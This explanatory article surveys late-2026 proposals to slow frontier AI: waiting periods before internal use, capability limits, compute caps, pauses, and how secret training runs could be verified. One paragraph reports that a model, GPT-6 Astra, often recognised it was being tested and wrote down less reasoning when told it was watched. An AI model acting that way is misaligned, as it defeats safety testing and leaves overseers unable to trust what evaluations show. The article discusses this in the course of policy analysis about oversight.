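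- Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to let them in, as Anthropic has begun to do, so that they could check whether its safety practices were adequate and whether staff followed them.

These duties begin with training, so a company couldn't escape them by keeping a model away from customers.

The other two elements would slow development. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants the wait in order to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. For the last element, pacing itself, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

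The government could also block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the researchers who ran its safety tests had warned the company that they could not say whether the model was safe. Under Amodei's law, an agency could have blocked that release.

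But the same case shows how hard the agency's job would be. About half the time, Astra could tell that it was being tested, so its good behaviour didn't prove much. When the testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down a lot less. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project concedes that officials can't avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is this poor, but in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) he still prefers their judgement to that of a company weighing the risks of its own business.

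Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An official can count chips without deciding whether a model is safe. A moderate cap might not buy much time, though. In Gan's model, if every lab cut the share of its computing power used for capability research from 50% to 25%, the takeoff would last 22 months instead of 18. The delay is short because the labs' total computing power keeps growing, so a slower lab has more of it by the time it reaches each later stage. Mowshowitz writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that the computer scientist Boaz Barak also thinks safety requires some cap on the rate of progress, but doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

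The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues in Fist and Khan, *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, for preparing now for a possible slowdown without yet committing to one. The government would first specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. The institute isn't certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harm from badly designed regulation.

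In early December 2026, Amodei's principles were still a proposal. In *AI #196*, his roundup for late November, Mowshowitz noted that senators were calling for action on AI. One dispute is whether a federal law should prevent states from passing their own. Amodei wants it mainly to set minimum standards, which states could exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want companies that comply to be protected from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Amodei supports these as ways to restrain China, so they would do little to slow American companies.

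### Limits that the companies would set together

Altman and Brockman worried instead that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. So they proposed a limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may be, which could rise as safety techniques improve and humans become more capable. Developers would also have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the test should be whether people can still monitor what the model does.

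OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures a model's average uncertainty about the next piece of text. A score of 10 equals the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but it reflects little of the skill a model gains after pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that it misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is difficult to compare between labs, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. GPT-5 owed much of its strength to post-training, so a limit on perplexity alone could have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger GPT-5.

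The proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. OpenAI did say it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and it thinks every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. But a lab could sincerely make that commitment and still race forward because it believed its own system would stay under control.

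Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia have already signed one joint agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Even making every lab use a quarter of its computing power for safety would only lower the model's chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%.

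### What a 60-day wait would buy

The waiting period is the easiest of these measures to quantify. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added it to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress might accelerate. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait, like the one Anthropic has adopted, would delay it by 37 days.

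The total delay is more than 60 days because the company has to wait again for each new model. It is still small because staff keep doing research during each wait. They use the best model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly worse.

The sum that gave the cost of Anthropic's 14-day rule works for a wait of any length. If each new model makes research k times as fast as the previous one did, a wait of W days costs

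W − W/k = W(1 − 1/k)

If k is 1.5 and the wait is 60 days, the company loses 20 days per model. Over six models it loses 120 days, which happens to be close to Gould and Bostock's result. A rule that stopped all capability research during each wait would cost it 360 days. (The six models and the 1.5 are invented, and the AI Futures Project's model is much more detailed.)

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop, also supposed that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he called the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Six full waits would total 84 days, more than twice the 37 days that Gould and Bostock found.

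Longer waits also seem to delay superintelligence less per day of waiting. The 14-day rule delays it by 2.6 times the length of the wait, and the 60-day rule by 2.1 times. One likely reason is that a longer wait slows progress more, so the model waiting to be used isn't as far ahead of the one in use.

Lifland made similar estimates for two earlier milestones, using his group's model. In this table, his figures are in the middle two columns and Gould and Bostock's are in the last:

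| Rule | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months for 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months for 60–90 days | 126 days |

In Lifland's model, the effect of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. He thinks the real effect is slightly larger.

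All these estimates come from one group's model, so their agreement doesn't confirm them. They depend on how much each new model speeds up research, which is very uncertain. If a new model hardly helps, k is close to 1 and the wait barely slows research, but the loop that the rule is meant to restrain is also weak. Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges. He also assumed that the 60–90 day rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might try to advance in steps too small to count.

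annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way to close that gap. Each version of a model would have to wait if any version in its family was substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. Small steps would then add up. Her rule wouldn't stop a company from continuing to train a model during the wait. If it did, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better training methods would pile up in the meantime, ready to produce a sudden jump.

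Amodei wrote in September that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his rules in their current form wouldn't provide that much time. If longer waits also delay superintelligence by about twice their length, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months, and probably longer because of diminishing returns. Under Amodei's proposal, the agency could impose a wait that long. The AI Futures Project has suggested a rule that AI research may use only models trained at least nine months earlier.

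### Slow down, or stop and negotiate?

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He also points to AI's great benefits and says he believes it can be built safely.

Lifland wants the opposite order. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international deal, such as Plan A's verified slowdown or a global moratorium. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Meanwhile, the United States would look for ways to slow China down.

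Much of this disagreement comes from different estimates of how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, even with AI helping with research. No American lead over China is anywhere near that long, so he thinks a deal is probably necessary. Amodei also thinks the risks can become "very small", but Lifland notes that Amodei barely mentions international coordination and seems to expect a domestic slowdown to be enough.

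Gan's model gives a rough idea of what each length of delay might be worth. In it, a year of safety research at the normal pace multiplies the danger still ahead by about 0.36. If labs could fit the whole delay in before the dangerous period began, the 75% chance of catastrophe would fall to:

- about 62% with a delay of 126 days
- about 39% with one year
- about 16% with two years
- about 2% with four years

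The real benefit would be smaller, because a waiting period spreads its delay through the takeoff and keeps dangerous models in use for longer. Gan also set the pace of safety learning to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project, so the figures can't settle an argument between that group and Amodei. But they show how someone could accept that four months would help and still think it far too little.

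Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, and he puts the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. He hopes for an extra year or two, which is mostly longer than that lead. Tighter export controls could widen it, and an American slowdown would probably slow China somewhat too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could regulate on its own without necessarily needing an agreement. That is a good reason to think the United States could delay for several months without falling behind, but it doesn't support a delay of many years.

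Others want a pause because they think time is very short. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said in November that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months, and he called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. If he is right, a law that takes Congress a year to pass would come too late.

Rodriguez points out that customers could keep using ChatGPT or Claude during a pause on building stronger models, and she thinks today's models could still transform science and medicine. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* similarly expects current capabilities to support years of growth. This partly answers Amodei's point about benefits, but today's models may be unable to help with some diseases.

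Another worry is that development wouldn't restart after a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that heavy investment is driving current progress and that a pause would scare investors away, leaving only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress. wolajacy also thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in chip contracts would struggle to survive a long pause. But someone who thinks safety needs ten years may not mind if investors leave for five of them, so this argument will mostly persuade people who already think the risk is moderate.

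There was little diplomacy for either side to build on. Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help build trust but doesn't limit what either country trains. Semafor notes that China's top diplomat had said Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation, but that isn't an agreement to slow down either.

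### Would the rules protect the companies that wrote them?

Some opponents think the speed limit would mainly help the companies asking for it. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that frontier labs can afford many lawyers, so regulation would let them write the rules and keep competitors out. He also complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports.

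The objection about lawyers is stronger against some of Amodei's rules than others. Risk assessments and licensed tests probably cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so they do favour companies that are already rich. A waiting period does the reverse, because it gives followers time to catch up and most hurts the company whose new models would speed up its research most, which is usually the leader. In annawang's version, models below a minimum level of capability wouldn't have to wait, so the rule probably wouldn't affect a video start-up.

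The cost of developing a cutting-edge model is also a much bigger obstacle for start-ups than legal fees. By one estimate from May 2026, only five companies could afford it. Rules that apply only to such models therefore can't exclude many competitors, although they could exclude more if training became much cheaper.

Le Pogam's complaint about officials is harder to answer. He overstated it, since Amodei did ask for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. But a government that wanted to punish a company for political reasons could still find a risk in that company's next model. Lifland admits that there are "many huge problems" with giving the government this power. One of the five criteria that Fist, Khan and colleagues set in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* is that a policy shouldn't create an apparatus open to misuse, for instance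 by concentrating power in a few companies. A cap on computing power would have the advantage of leaving officials less discretion than the authority to decide which models are too dangerous.

### How would anyone catch a secret training run?

A rule that binds everyone works only if cheating is hard to hide, and the plans need quite different things for that.

Under Altman and Brockman's plan, rivals would have to trust each other's perplexity figures. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Even honest figures would cover only the models that a company chose to measure. To detect a hidden model, the companies would need an outside body that could find every large training run and test each resulting model the same way.

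Amodei's waiting period needs proof of when a model existed and what staff used it for. In annawang's design, the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights, and the wait starts when the auditor receives it. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so the auditor can later confirm, without seeing the weights, that a model in use has finished its wait. Waits would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to appear, such as those that arise when many copies of a model work together.

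A hash can't be used to detect a model that the company never registers. Someone, most likely an embedded evaluator, would have to find it by comparing the computing power the company had used with the training runs it had declared. The evaluator would also have to watch how staff used new models during the wait. This is easier under annawang's rule, which allows only safety testing, than under Anthropic's, which exempts safety research and lets the company decide what counts. She would let the auditor approve early use in an emergency, for example if a harmful model was already causing damage and a newly trained one could counter it.

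A complete pause is simpler to police inside one country, because any large training run would break it, whatever the model was for. Lifland's plan could therefore begin with American inspectors alone. But while American companies paused, the US government would need to know whether China was using the time to overtake them, and it can't put evaluators inside Chinese companies without China's consent.

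An international deal would require each country to let the other check its data centres without revealing its secrets. Fist and colleagues recommend developing the technology for this faster, so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements. That suggests the existing tools aren't good enough. Semafor described Plan A's methods for preventing cheating as "pretty far-out".

Inspectors would have the best chance of finding a project that needed an enormous data centre, because it would use so many chips and so much electricity. But as training methods improve, a developer can reach the same capability with fewer chips, so a limit that catches every dangerous project today may miss one five years from now. MIRI's draft agreement would ban some research as well as large training runs, but a few people working on better algorithms would be much harder to detect than a data centre.
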